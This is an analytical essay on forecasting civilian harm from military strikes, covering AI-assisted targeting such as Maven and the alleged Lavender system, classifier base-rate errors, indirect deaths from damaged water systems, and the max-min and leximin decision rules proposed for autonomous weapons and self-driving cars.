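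Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it. Zee News found no evidence in the reporting that Maven had malfunctioned. Both the denial and the criticism of the staff could be true, because the staff may have relied on the software for a check it was never meant to perform. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already flagged some anomalies.

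Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. The mission made the same finding about a strike in Lamerd, where a weapon scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. Without the forecast for the Lamerd strike, it is impossible to tell whether planners misjudged where the pellets would go or expected them to hit the sports complex and homes.

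At Minab, the outdated entry caused the attackers to choose the wrong target. It would also have made any casualty forecast inaccurate, because an analyst who believed the building was military would have counted civilians around it but not the children inside.

### Why mislabelled people vanish from the forecast

A similar problem arises when software decides which individuals are fighters. Imagine 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters, and a classifier that correctly labels 95% of the fighters and 95% of the civilians. The list of people it labels as fighters will contain 47.5 fighters (0.95 × 50) and 47.5 civilians (0.05 × 950). Half of the people on the list are civilians, although the classifier is right 95% of the time.

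This happens because civilians outnumber fighters 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a small share of civilians produces as many names as correctly flagging a large share of fighters. The same classifier is much less reliable where fighters are rare than where they are common.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Correct labels in each group | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
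|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% | 190 | 40 | 17% |
| 50 | 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |
| 50 | 99% | 49.5 | 9.5 | 16% |

A developer who tests the classifier on equal numbers of fighters and civilians would find that only 5% of the people it flags are civilians. That figure would badly understate the share of civilians among those flagged in a town where one person in 20 is a fighter.

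If an armed force attacks all 95 people flagged in the example, each while alone, and every attack succeeds, it kills 47 or 48 civilians on average. The forecast of incidental harm is still zero for each attack, because nobody else is nearby. Neither the expected-deaths rule nor the max-min rule can prevent this, because a payoff table that counts only bystanders leaves out harm to the person under attack.

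A forecaster could add the missing risk:

expected civilian deaths = expected deaths among bystanders + (chance that the target is a civilian × chance that the target dies)

If a bystander has a 10% risk of death, the usual forecast is 0.1 expected civilian deaths. If the target also has a 50% chance of being a civilian and will certainly die, the corrected forecast is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. The 2015 US method has no term for the chance that the target is a civilian. It treats identification as a condition that is either met or not, so once someone has confirmed the target, the calculation leaves out any remaining doubt.

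Mistaking a civilian for a combatant lowers the estimate of civilian harm and also raises the estimate of military gain, because the attacker counts the death as a gain. The error can persist after the attack, as it did when official figures listed Razzo's relatives as Islamic State. Anyone who checks the classifier against those figures will count its mistakes as successes.

How a military classifies the people it kills can determine a campaign's official civilian toll. US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific have killed more than 200 people since September 2025, according to NDTV's *US Military Operations Killed 153 Civilians, Wounded 243 In 2025*. The Trump administration calls the targets "narco-terrorists", and the US command responsible for the region reported that none of its operations in 2025 had "more likely than not" caused civilian casualties. Human Rights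 Watch and Amnesty International consider the strikes unlawful killings. The two sides disagree mainly about who the dead were and whether anyone could lawfully attack them, and forecasting blast effects cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What is alleged about Israeli software in Gaza

The best-known allegations about using software to label people as militants concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that scored people on how likely they were to be militants. According to these officers, the system flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. They said the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that a person often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

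If one in ten of the flagged people really were misidentified, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people as militants. That 10% is the share of wrong names on the list, so it corresponds to the 50% in the example above, not to the 5% error rate. By that measure, Lavender would be far better than the imaginary classifier.

The officers also said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians when targeting a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 when targeting a senior commander. In December 2024, the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. Such a limit works like a high non-combatant casualty value, since officers need no further approval for strikes within it.

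Both publications reported that the army often estimated how many people were in a building by using mobile phone data to judge how many residents had left the neighbourhood. If a house normally held ten people and half of the neighbourhood seemed to have left, the software would estimate five. As in the earlier house example, this average could be wrong for nearly every house. Families who stay may also take in relatives from elsewhere, so a house that normally holds ten people could hold 20.

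Phones are an uncertain guide to how many civilians are in an area. Young children don't carry them, and a phone with a flat battery looks the same as one whose owner has left. In an area without electricity, software that tracks phones could record an evacuation that never happened.

The Israeli military denies the central claims. It said it doesn't use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts check each target independently and that it doesn't carry out strikes whose expected incidental harm is excessive. It acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods were lawful.

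The allegations come largely from anonymous officers, and the military has not published the data needed to test them. With strike records, which would contain the casualties expected for each attack, outsiders could check the reported allowances and the method of counting residents. They can't tell from the death toll alone whether the army forecast it wrongly or forecast it correctly and accepted it.

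### Who checks after a strike

Forecasts of civilian harm improve only if someone compares them with what happened. Defense Daily quotes the argument that correcting forecasts that are systematically too high would give commanders more freedom to act, while correcting those that are too low would protect civilians. It also reports that the Pentagon maintains that its process is rigorous and that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes.

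Recalibrating forecasts against inaccurate records can make them worse. Suppose planners forecast 0.1 civilian deaths for each of 1,000 strikes, or 100 in total. The strikes actually kill 300 civilians, but the military records only 50. An analyst who trusts the records will conclude that the forecasts were twice as high as they should be and halve them to 0.05 per strike, when the true average is 0.3.

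Official counts of civilian deaths can be lower than independent ones. The Pentagon concluded that three US strikes in Yemen in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians and wounded 243. One of them hit the port of Ras Isa and killed 80, according to Outlook India's *Pentagon Review Confirms 153 Civilian Deaths From US Campaign Against Yemen Houthis*. Independent monitors counted at least 238 civilian deaths in the whole campaign. The gap may narrow, because in February 2026 Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents reported by non-governmental organisations. For 2024, the Pentagon had acknowledged only two civilian deaths from all its operations.

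RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed the Pentagon's procedures for Congress in 2022. It found considerable weaknesses in how the military assessed, investigated and responded to civilian harm. It also found that intelligence staff focused on the enemy and often had few resources to study nearby civilians.

The Pentagon began a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response that year to address such problems. About 200 people worked on it, including roughly 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, according to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. They helped commanders map where civilians were, checked that targets were military, compiled no-strike lists and suggested smaller weapons.

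Allam reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. In a statement after the Minab strike, carried in Al Bayan's *البنتاجون يعيد تقييم جهوده للحد من الأضرار المدنية بالعمليات العسكرية*, the Pentagon instead said that the effort was under "strategic reassessment" and that the regional commands had absorbed its functions.

Some of the work continued within the commands, but with far fewer people. A US official told NPR that Central Command had only one staff member assigned to reducing civilian casualties, and that commands were paying for analysts from their own budgets. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, July 2026) reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The assistant may help the remaining staff read reports faster, but it can't replace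 missing records.

The investigation into the Minab strike shows how long any lessons can take to become public. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised that the Pentagon would "get to the truth" and share it, as Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported. By October, officials said the report had been almost complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told some staff they intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. Defence bills in both chambers of Congress contain provisions to force the report's release, but negotiators have yet to agree on a final text.

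## Can the harm that follows an attack later be predicted?

An attack can kill people far from the explosion weeks or months later. These indirect effects, called reverberating effects, can occur when a hospital or water supply fails, for example. Orr, writing for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, describes a strike that destroys a water station and perhaps contributes to a cholera epidemic. The American casualty estimate described earlier would leave out those victims because it counts people inside the buildings near the target.

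### From a power line to a cholera death

If the radar at the edge of the village ran on a power line that also supplied a pumping station, the attackers could cut the line instead of bombing the radar. The station would then run on a diesel generator until the fuel ran out. Once the pumps stopped, sewage would back up, and it could seep into leaking drinking-water pipes that had lost their pressure. Some of the people who drank the water would catch cholera, and some of them would die.

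Specialists could estimate every link in this chain, though each would need different information.

| Link | Who could estimate it, and from what | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The power cut outlasts the station's fuel | Electrical engineers, from grid maps, repair times and diesel stocks | 50% |
| Sewage then reaches the drinking water | Water engineers, from the position and condition of the pipes | 40% |
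| People who drink the water fall ill | Epidemiologists, from earlier outbreaks | 5% of 50,000 residents |
| A person who falls ill dies | Doctors, from patient records | 0.2% |

The first three estimates are invented. The last is close to the rate in Yemen, where cholera killed 3,500 people in more than two million reported cases, according to *The impact of attacks on urban services II*, an article in the International Review of the Red Cross. Multiplying the estimates gives the expected number of deaths:

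0.5 × 0.4 × 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.002 = 1

That average combines two very different outcomes. There is an 80% chance that no sewage gets into the water and nobody dies, and a 20% chance of an outbreak with 2,500 cases and about five deaths.

If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could lie anywhere from one sixteenth of a death to 16 deaths. The extremes require all four errors to point the same way. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a range from about a quarter of a death to four deaths is more realistic. In a war, though, the errors are often linked. For example, a blockade that causes diesel to run out also keeps out chlorine and medicine. Climate scientists call this kind of accumulating doubt a "cascade of uncertainty".

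The expected-deaths rule and the max-min rule treat this harm very differently. Cutting the power line would cause one expected death among the 50,000 residents, an average risk of 0.002% each. If bombing the radar would expose a single watchman to a 1% risk of death, it would cause 0.01 expected deaths, so the expected-deaths rule favors bombing. The max-min rule favors cutting the power line, even though that would kill 100 times as many people on average, because the watchman's risk is far higher than any resident's. Even a baby with 100 times the average risk would have only a 0.2% chance of dying. Reverberating effects usually spread small risks over many people, so the max-min rule gives them almost no weight, however good the forecast is.

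### What happened in Yemen and Basrah

Researchers know a great deal about how explosions damage water systems and how dirty water spreads disease, but much less about how often an attack causes an outbreak. *The impact of attacks on urban services II* cites a review of nearly 4,000 articles on water and sanitation work in humanitarian crises, only six of which found a significant effect on health. Engineers who repair water systems in wars generally assume that the damage endangers health and rarely work with the epidemiologists who could test this.

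By 2020, the war in Yemen had damaged or destroyed 10 of the country's 33 water treatment plants and five of its 12 wastewater plants. Most cholera cases seem to have come from areas where the wastewater plants were not working. But fuel shortages had also stopped pumps, fewer than half of Yemenis had soap, and private vendors may have spread cholera by selling untreated water. Some researchers blame changes in rainfall. There were more than 145 air strikes on water and sanitation facilities, and nobody could show which cholera cases, if any, resulted from a particular strike.

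Attributing an outbreak to a strike requires ruling out other causes, but a planner only needs to estimate how much the strike would raise the risk. A UNICEF employee warned that Yemen was "just one airstrike away from an unstoppable epidemic". That was a usable forecast, even though it would have been hard to prove afterwards that any single strike was responsible.

The Iraqi city of Basrah shows how long the delay can be. Attacks in 2003 damaged the canal that brought its fresh water. In 2015, the authorities had to return to using water from a salty river, and more than 2,000 cases of cholera followed. By then, sewage had been standing in the streets for decades because foreign contractors had abandoned an unfinished treatment plant after the fighting of 1991. Anyone forecasting only one year ahead in 2003 would have missed the outbreak. To predict it, they would have had to look 12 years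 ahead and foresee how the city would be governed.

Identical attacks can also have different effects, because years of war leave a system with fewer spare pumps, less fuel and fewer engineers. An estimate made before the first strike is therefore likely to be too low for the tenth. The last step, from disease to death, also varies widely. Among nearly a million refugees who fled Rwanda in 1994, water-related diseases killed more than 40,000, or over 4% of the refugees. In Yemen, cholera killed about 0.2% of those who caught it.

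### How forecasts for Gaza compared with a survey

In February 2024, researchers from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine and Johns Hopkins University projected how many more people would die in Gaza by 6 August because of the war. Their totals, reported by Michigan Public (2024), include deaths from injuries and disease.

| Scenario | Without epidemics | With epidemics |
|---|---|---|
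| Ceasefire | 6,550 | 11,580 |
| Fighting continues as before | 58,260 | 66,720 |
| Escalation | 74,290 | 85,750 |

In the projections, epidemics add between about 5,000 and 11,500 deaths, while a ceasefire prevents more than 50,000. The biggest unknown was therefore a political decision, which no model of disease could predict. One of the researchers, Paul Spiegel, called the figures "projections, not predictions". A projection estimates what will happen under stated conditions, but a decision rule also requires an estimate of how likely those conditions are.

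Abukmail, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling excess mortality from non-communicable diseases during wartime*, explain how the team projected deaths from chronic illness. They simulated groups of patients with heart disease, stroke, severe kidney disease, type 1 diabetes and three kinds of cancer. In each scenario, a certain share of the patients received treatment, and the team took the risks of dying with and without treatment mostly from studies of patients elsewhere. They then calculated:

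excess deaths = deaths projected in wartime − deaths expected without the war

The 1,000 simulations projected 2,480 excess deaths over six months if the fighting continued as before, with a range from 1,977 to 3,061. Heart disease accounted for almost four in five of these deaths. The range reflects uncertainty about treatment and survival in that scenario, but not the chance that the scenario was wrong.

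The team later compared its projections with a survey of households in Gaza. For the first ten months of the war, its models projected 10,056 deaths from causes other than injury, made up of 3,959 from chronic illness, 5,782 from infections and 315 among mothers and newborns. The estimate based on the survey was about 5,700 for the same period, with a range from 3,000 to 8,300. The projection was about three-quarters higher than this estimate and above the survey's range.

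Abukmail and colleagues had expected their chronic illness model to underestimate deaths, since it left out common conditions such as type 2 diabetes. The infection model may explain much of the gap, but we can't tell from this comparison because the survey didn't separate the causes of death. The figure of 5,700 also assumes that people died at a constant rate over the survey's 15 months. If later months were worse, fewer people died in the first ten and the projection was less accurate. An error of a factor of about two is still respectable for a projection made during a war. But the models covered about two million people, and errors about particular places can cancel out in a total that large, but not in a forecast for one strike.

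For the survey, a team led by Michael Spagat sent interviewers to 2,000 households, starting on 30 December 2024. The team estimated 75,200 violent and 16,300 non-violent deaths since the start of the war, according to Cyprus Mail's *Gaza deaths in wars first 15 months higher than reported* (2026). The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and Mark Zlochin argue that the survey may have counted some deaths twice, according to Eyal's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* (2026). If the critics are right, the models may have overestimated indirect deaths by even more than the comparison suggests.

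Other researchers have worked on single links in the chain from an attack to later harm. Checchi and Jamaluddine (2025) built a model that estimates how many children in Gaza are acutely malnourished from their calorie intake. It could help forecast the effect of a blockade, but to use it for an attack on a bakery, a forecaster would first have to estimate how much less each child would eat.

### Why a ratio for a whole war does not fit one strike

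The ratio of indirect to direct deaths varies too much between wars to be useful for predicting how many indirect deaths will follow a strike. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment*, a 2025 overview, reports that about 95% of deaths in the civil war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo were not due to weapons, which is 19 non-violent deaths for each violent one. The Gaza survey found more than four violent deaths for each non-violent one.

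Those figures include people who would have died anyway. Newser's *Gaza Deaths Exceed Health Ministry Estimate* reports that 8,530 of the non-violent deaths in Gaza were excess deaths, about one for every nine violent deaths. A 2024 projection in The Lancet used four indirect deaths for every direct one, so a planner who relied on it would have overestimated the ratio by a factor of about 35 for the period up to the end of the survey. The ratio may have risen since, because the survey ended before the famine in Gaza.

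Even a correct ratio would mislead a planner about a single strike. A bomb that wrecks an unstaffed pumping station kills nobody directly, so any ratio gives an estimate of zero indirect deaths. For a bomb that kills four soldiers in an empty desert, the Congolese ratio gives an estimate of 76 indirect deaths, although the bomb damages nothing that civilians use. Multiplying by a ratio therefore gives the lowest estimates for attacks on infrastructure, where reverberating effects matter most.

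The ratios also include deaths that no particular attack caused, such as those due to blockades, displacement and unpaid health workers. Article 36 (2020), a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, acknowledges that the causal link between indirect deaths and specific military actions becomes "diffuse and opaque". A ratio can show that a war kills far more people than bombing does directly, but a forecast for one attack has to start from what that attack would damage.

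### Do attacks reduce later violence?

An attack can also change how many people the enemy kills later. Leben's method depends on this number, because he accepts civilian deaths only if more people would otherwise have died. He suggests that American drone strikes may have rallied more enemies than they eliminated, which would count against the strikes under his method, but he gives no figures.

Some of the best evidence comes from Vietnam, where the US military used a computer to grade the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. The program turned answers to 169 questions into a score, then rounded it to one of five grades. Hamlets with worse grades received more bombing. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, published in 2018, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores. A hamlet just below a rounding threshold was almost identical to one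 just above it, but its lower grade made bombing more likely. Comparing the two groups is therefore close to running an experiment in which bombing is assigned at random.

Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the communist insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. Because the hamlets were so similar, the military is unlikely to have just bombed places where violence was already rising. But the result applies most directly to hamlets near a threshold, and to heavy bombing rather than a single guided missile.

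Studies of drone strikes in Pakistan have produced mixed results. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi compared districts and weeks with and without strikes, and found that strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks. In *The Wane of Command* (2021), Anouk Rigterink compared strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed one, and found that groups carried out more attacks after losing their leader. She thinks the new leaders struggled to control their followers. Both findings could be true, since strikes might suppress militants in one district while a leader's death makes his group more violent elsewhere.

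Civilian deaths can affect later violence. In a 2010 working paper, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, Luke Condra and colleagues found that insurgent violence rose in Afghan districts where NATO-led forces had killed or injured civilians, and stayed higher for months. They didn't find the same lasting pattern in Iraq. In a later study of Iraq, *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Jacob Shapiro did find a short-term effect. Attacks on the American-led coalition rose after it killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them.

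The findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Dell and Querubin measured the effect of bombing a place, Rigterink measured the effect of killing a leader, and Condra and his colleagues measured the effect of harming civilians. The studies also covered different weapons and periods, and only some had anything close to a random comparison. A forecaster therefore can't take a general figure for "lives saved per strike" from this research, or even be sure that it would be positive. The Afghan and Iraqi results do give a military reason to avoid killing civilians, in addition to the moral one.

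### Which later deaths must an attacker count?

The duty of proportionality in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to consider incidental harm that "may be expected". *The impact of attacks on urban services II* interprets this to include every reasonably foreseeable reverberating effect. The US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual is narrower. Under the manual, attackers may leave out remote harms, but should count deaths that would follow very soon after an attack on a power plant because a connected hospital lost power.

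The narrower reading is more practical because commanders can't investigate every possible consequence, and the later ones depend on other people's choices, such as whether the enemy repairs the power line or sells the diesel. But a delay alone is a poor reason to ignore a death, and attackers should discount later harm only to the extent that it is less certain. If patients will almost certainly die when a hospital's fuel runs out in three weeks, their deaths are easier to foresee than the death of a driver who might pass the target this afternoon.

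Another weakness of a standard based on foreseeability is that an attacker who never consults a water engineer will foresee very little. The word "reasonably" is meant to prevent this, because it refers to what a careful commander would have found out. A careful commander can also learn more about the state of the pumps and pipes as a war goes on. An autonomous weapon that relies on data from the first week may therefore miss harm that its users should foresee by the second year.

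In November 2022, more than 80 states, including the United States, endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised that their armed forces would take into account the reasonably foreseeable indirect effects on civilians. The declaration is not legally binding, and Russia, China and Israel did not endorse it. Campaigners had wanted states to commit to avoiding explosive weapons with wide-area effects in towns and cities, but the text only commits them to restricting or refraining from such use "as appropriate", which leaves each military to decide what is appropriate. Others object that the declaration casts suspicion on lawful weapons and puts pressure on armies that already try to follow the rules, while their enemies hide among civilians.

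Both objections have some merit, but the promise to consider indirect effects is still useful if armed forces collect the necessary information. Without it, an army can nominally keep the promise by stating that it foresaw no indirect effects. *Understanding Civilian Harm from the Indirect or Reverberating Effects* (Morais Figueiredo and Young, 2024) reports on a workshop about how to collect this information.

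### How far ahead to look, and what to do when the forecast fails

Leben accepts that some forecasts are impossible. He describes President Truman's choice in 1945 between invading Japan and dropping atomic bombs. An invasion might have killed perhaps half a million Americans and caused millions of Japanese casualties, while the bombs killed between 150,000 and 200,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If those were the only options and the figures were right, Truman could have applied either of the main decision rules. But he could also have waited, negotiated or continued the blockade, and each option required guesses about how Japan's leaders would respond. Leben concludes that the answer may be "forever beyond the reach of any human or machine".

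He adds, correctly, that people can still answer other moral questions. But a machine would have to recognise which questions it can't answer, and the size of an attack is not a reliable guide. Justifying even a single drone strike by the attacks it will prevent next year raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

No fixed period suits every forecast. A forecast needs to cover hours for blast injuries, weeks or months for a failed water supply, and perhaps longer for untreated heart disease. A sensible limit is the point beyond which estimates are no better than guesses. The limit should be the same for benefits and harms, because a planner who counts the lives saved by a shorter war but ignores deaths from a broken sewage plant has biased the result before applying any rule. Leaving harm beyond the limit out of the table amounts to assuming that it is zero. *The impact of attacks on urban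 services II* instead recommends a precautionary approach, in which planners assume that the causal chain exists even if they can't prove it.

One way to apply that approach is to widen the margin, for example by counting the power-line attack as four deaths rather than one. This works when specialists can give a credible range. But the upper end of the range grows with every link in the chain of effects, until a cautious enough planner could never attack anything connected to a city's infrastructure. Choosing the size of the margin is also a moral decision, though it can look like a technical one.

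A weapon could instead abstain from attacking. This avoids killing people based on a guess, but the radar stays in use and may help the enemy kill others. If the enemy learns that the weapon doesn't attack when it is uncertain, it also has a reason to connect its equipment to civilian power lines.

Referring the decision to a person takes time, during which the target may move or the weapon may lose contact. It also achieves little if the person has the same information and only a few seconds to approve. The delay is worthwhile when the person can find out more, such as how much diesel the station has, or choose another method, such as cutting the line where engineers can repair it within a day. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, wants armed forces to test the likely humanitarian, political and economic consequences of an attack in detailed, constantly updated digital models.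 She classes this as difficult, and the models would still depend on the estimates in the table above.

The best default for an autonomous weapon is to abstain whenever an attack could disable a service that civilians depend on, and to refer the case to a person if there's time. Planners are better placed to add further protection, because they can consult engineers and doctors before an operation, map the pumps, power lines and treatment plants whose failure would affect the most people, and put them on a no-strike list. The weapon then has to recognise a location on a map, which is much easier than predicting an epidemic.

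## How does the max-min rule choose?

Two rules are called max-min. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s for decisions in which nobody knows how likely the possible circumstances are. It selects the action with the least bad worst case. The other, which Rawls made famous, compares people instead of circumstances and selects the action under which the worst-off person fares best. Leben's ethics engine uses the second rule.

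### The worst case and the worst-off person

In an invented case, an army can attack a target at dawn or dusk. Two civilians, a baker and a driver, work beside it. Both usually leave by the main road before dawn, but if the road is closed, they are still there and a dawn attack kills them. At dusk, the baker is always away and the driver is always there.

| | Road open | Road closed |
|---|---|---|
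| Attack at dawn | Nobody dies | Both die |
| Attack at dusk | The driver dies | The driver dies |

If nobody can estimate how likely a closure is, Wald's rule selects dusk, because one death is a better worst case than two. If the chance of a closure is 10%, each civilian has a 90% chance of survival at dawn, while the driver is certain to die at dusk. The rule that favours the worst-off person therefore selects dawn.

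Leben's method requires that 10%. He first set the method out for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The machine estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then applies max-min across the people. Without the probabilities, the rule would rarely favour one action over another, because almost any crash or attack might kill somebody and the worst case for nearly every action would therefore include a death.

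Leben notes that people often call max-min pessimistic or safe, but that description fits Wald's rule better than Leben's. A weapon using Leben's rule would treat the 10% as accurate, as it would under the expected-deaths rule, so it would have no extra protection against a bad forecast.

### Leximin, step by step

Plain max-min gives no answer when the worst scores under two actions are equal. Leben therefore uses leximin, which compares the next-worst scores:

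1. Find the lowest score under each action.
2. Keep the action whose lowest score is highest, and discard the others.
3. If several actions tie, delete one copy of the tied score from each of them and return to step 1.
4. If no scores are left to delete, choose at random among the remaining actions.

The machine reaches step 4 only when the remaining actions give the same scores to different people, as with (8, 6, 3) and (3, 8, 6).

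In step 3, the machine deletes only one copy of the tied score from each option. Leben had earlier proposed deleting every copy, a version he called Maximin+. The two versions give different answers to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The worst score is death either way. Maximin+ deletes all the deaths, which leaves only unharmed people under both options, so it chooses at random. Leximin deletes one death from each option, which leaves four deaths if the tram stays on course and none if it is diverted, so it diverts the tram.

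Leben changed his mind because Maximin+ ranks the scores (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) equally, although the first set is better for one person and worse for nobody. Economists call the first set a Pareto improvement on the second. He proves that leximin always selects a Pareto improvement over the alternative. A rule that maximises the total score does too, so the proof is a reason to prefer leximin to Maximin+, but not a reason to prefer it to counting expected deaths.

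Under leximin, the number of people matters only after an exact tie, and estimated survival probabilities rarely tie exactly. If the worst-off person has a 5.01% chance of survival under one action and 5.00% under another, leximin selects the first action, however many other people die.

A designer could treat differences of less than five percentage points as ties, but then one action can rank above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Here are three invented actions, each affecting two people.

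| | Worst-off person's survival | Other person's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 10% | 20% |
| Action B | 7% | 50% |
| Action C | 4% | 90% |

B beats A, because 10% and 7% count as a tie and 50% is better than 20%. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because 10% is too far above 4% to count as a tie. Whichever action the machine picks, another one beats it. Sorting the scores into fixed bands, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, would avoid the circle, but a tiny error in a score near the edge of a band could then change the choice.

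Leben also applies leximin to sequences of actions. A chess program will sacrifice its queen if that wins the game, because only the final position counts. The ethics engine instead lists the lowest score at each stage and compares whole sequences, so that it doesn't put someone through terrible harm now for the sake of benefits later. In his example with six sequences, the lowest scores are −13, −1, 4, −33, −33 and −8. Leben names the second as the winner, but his rule selects the third. A weapon using this method would not choose a devastating first strike for the sake of the safer strikes it would make possible, unless every alternative led to something worse at some stage.

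### Four pedestrians and a passenger

Leben's example of a car that must either hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall shows a possible drawback of the max-min rule. Everyone starts with a 0.99 chance of survival. The figures for each action come from the summary in Philosophical Disquisitions.

| | Each pedestrian | Passenger | Lowest score | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.19 |
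| Swerve | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.97 |
| Brake, with 0.05 and 0.01 swapped | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| Swerve, with 0.05 and 0.01 swapped | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 4.01 |

The expected number of survivors is 4 × 0.05 + 0.99 = 1.19 if the car brakes and 4 × 0.99 + 0.01 = 3.97 if it swerves. Max-min selects braking, which results in almost three more expected deaths. Swapping the survival probabilities 0.05 and 0.01 would make the rule select swerving, although the expected number of survivors under either action would hardly change.

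The lowest chance of survival is four percentage points higher if the car brakes than if it swerves, so max-min selects braking, with nearly three fewer expected survivors. No individual gains those four points, because the worst-off person is a pedestrian if the car brakes and the passenger if it swerves. Braking rather than swerving raises the passenger's chance by 98 points and lowers each pedestrian's by 94. Max-min favors the passenger because his stake is slightly larger than any one pedestrian's, and the rule never adds the pedestrians' stakes together. With 400 pedestrians the car would still brake, leaving about 21 expected survivors instead of 396.

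Philosophical Disquisitions finds this result counterintuitive and reports two replies from Leben. The first is that any moral rule, followed consistently, will sometimes give counterintuitive results. This is true, but it doesn't help anyone choose between rules, because some results are much worse than others. The second is that people who did not know whether they would be the passenger or a pedestrian might favour max-min. This reply is much more important, because it is also the main argument for the rule.

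Leben rejects the objection, made by some engineers, that self-driving cars will never face such a choice. He notes that Americans drove about 3 trillion miles in 2014 and had around 30,000 fatal crashes, so cars ten times safer would still have about 3,000 a year. Only a small share of those would involve a dilemma, but he points out that the rule also affects routine adjustments, such as how close a car passes to a cyclist. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the philosopher Keeling also rejects the argument that these cases can be ignored because they won't happen.

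Another complaint is that the rule penalises people who protect themselves. If a car following it has to hit one of two motorcyclists, it will hit the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Leben replies convincingly that such dilemmas are too rare to make anyone stop wearing a helmet. He also argues that the choice is fair by definition if leximin is the best rule from the original position, but this assumes what critics dispute. A car following the expected-deaths rule would also hit the rider with the helmet, so the complaint is no reason to prefer that rule to max-min.

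### Would people choose max-min without knowing who they were?

Rawls argues for max-min from the original position, where people behind a "veil of ignorance" don't know who they are. In Leben's example, no self-interested person there would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because she might turn out to be Norwegian. Rawls concludes that she would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, since she could be that person.

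The argument connects the two rules called max-min. To someone behind the veil, each person's life is a circumstance she might find herself in. If she follows Wald's rule and guards against the worst circumstance, she favours the worst-off person. But Wald's rule is for cases in which the probabilities are unknown. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that this is not such a case, because she is equally likely to be anyone, and that she should therefore choose whatever gives the best result on average.

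Leben illustrates the disagreement with six people and two ways of distributing goods. Either everyone gets 10 units, or one person gets 120 and the other five get nothing. Max-min selects the equal distribution. Harsanyi's chooser selects the unequal one because she calculates that it is worth 120 × 1/6 = 20 units to her on average.

Many people would still take the certain 10, and they could be rational, because 120 units may not be twelve times as useful as 10. This defence doesn't work for the car. If life and death are the only outcomes that count, anyone who would rather live should want the higher chance of living. Someone who knows they are one of the five people, but not which one, has a 24% chance of survival if the car brakes (1.19 ÷ 5) and a 79% chance if it swerves (3.97 ÷ 5). Before learning which person they were, all five would ask the car to swerve, but max-min would make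 it brake.

Leben accepts that Harsanyi would be right if the chooser knew how many people were in each position. But following Rawls, he proposes a "thick" veil that hides those numbers. The chooser can't tell whether five people or five million get nothing, so she has no probabilities to multiply. Leben thinks this produces more cooperation between disabled and non-disabled people, because someone who knows that one person in 50 is paralysed will see paralysis as a 2% risk, while someone who doesn't know the numbers has to take a paralysed person's interests as seriously as her own.

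This answer gives the thick veil a purpose, but it doesn't show that fairness requires a thick veil. People who know the numbers but not their own positions have the same information and interests, so none of them can favour herself. Leben also writes that the chooser has "an equal probability of being any person", which supports Harsanyi, but soon afterwards writes that she has "no idea" what her chances are.

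Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities still needs a further reason to look only at the worst position, as max-min requires. She could instead treat every position as equally likely, or choose the option she would regret least.

The thick veil also, oddly, lets the chooser use the car's estimate that a pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival, but not its count of four pedestrians, which is far more reliable. Leximin needs that count to cancel deaths on one side against deaths on the other. Leben gave up Maximin+ for Leximin, though he believes Rawls would have favoured Maximin+. Maximin+ does not need the count, so it fits the thick veil better.

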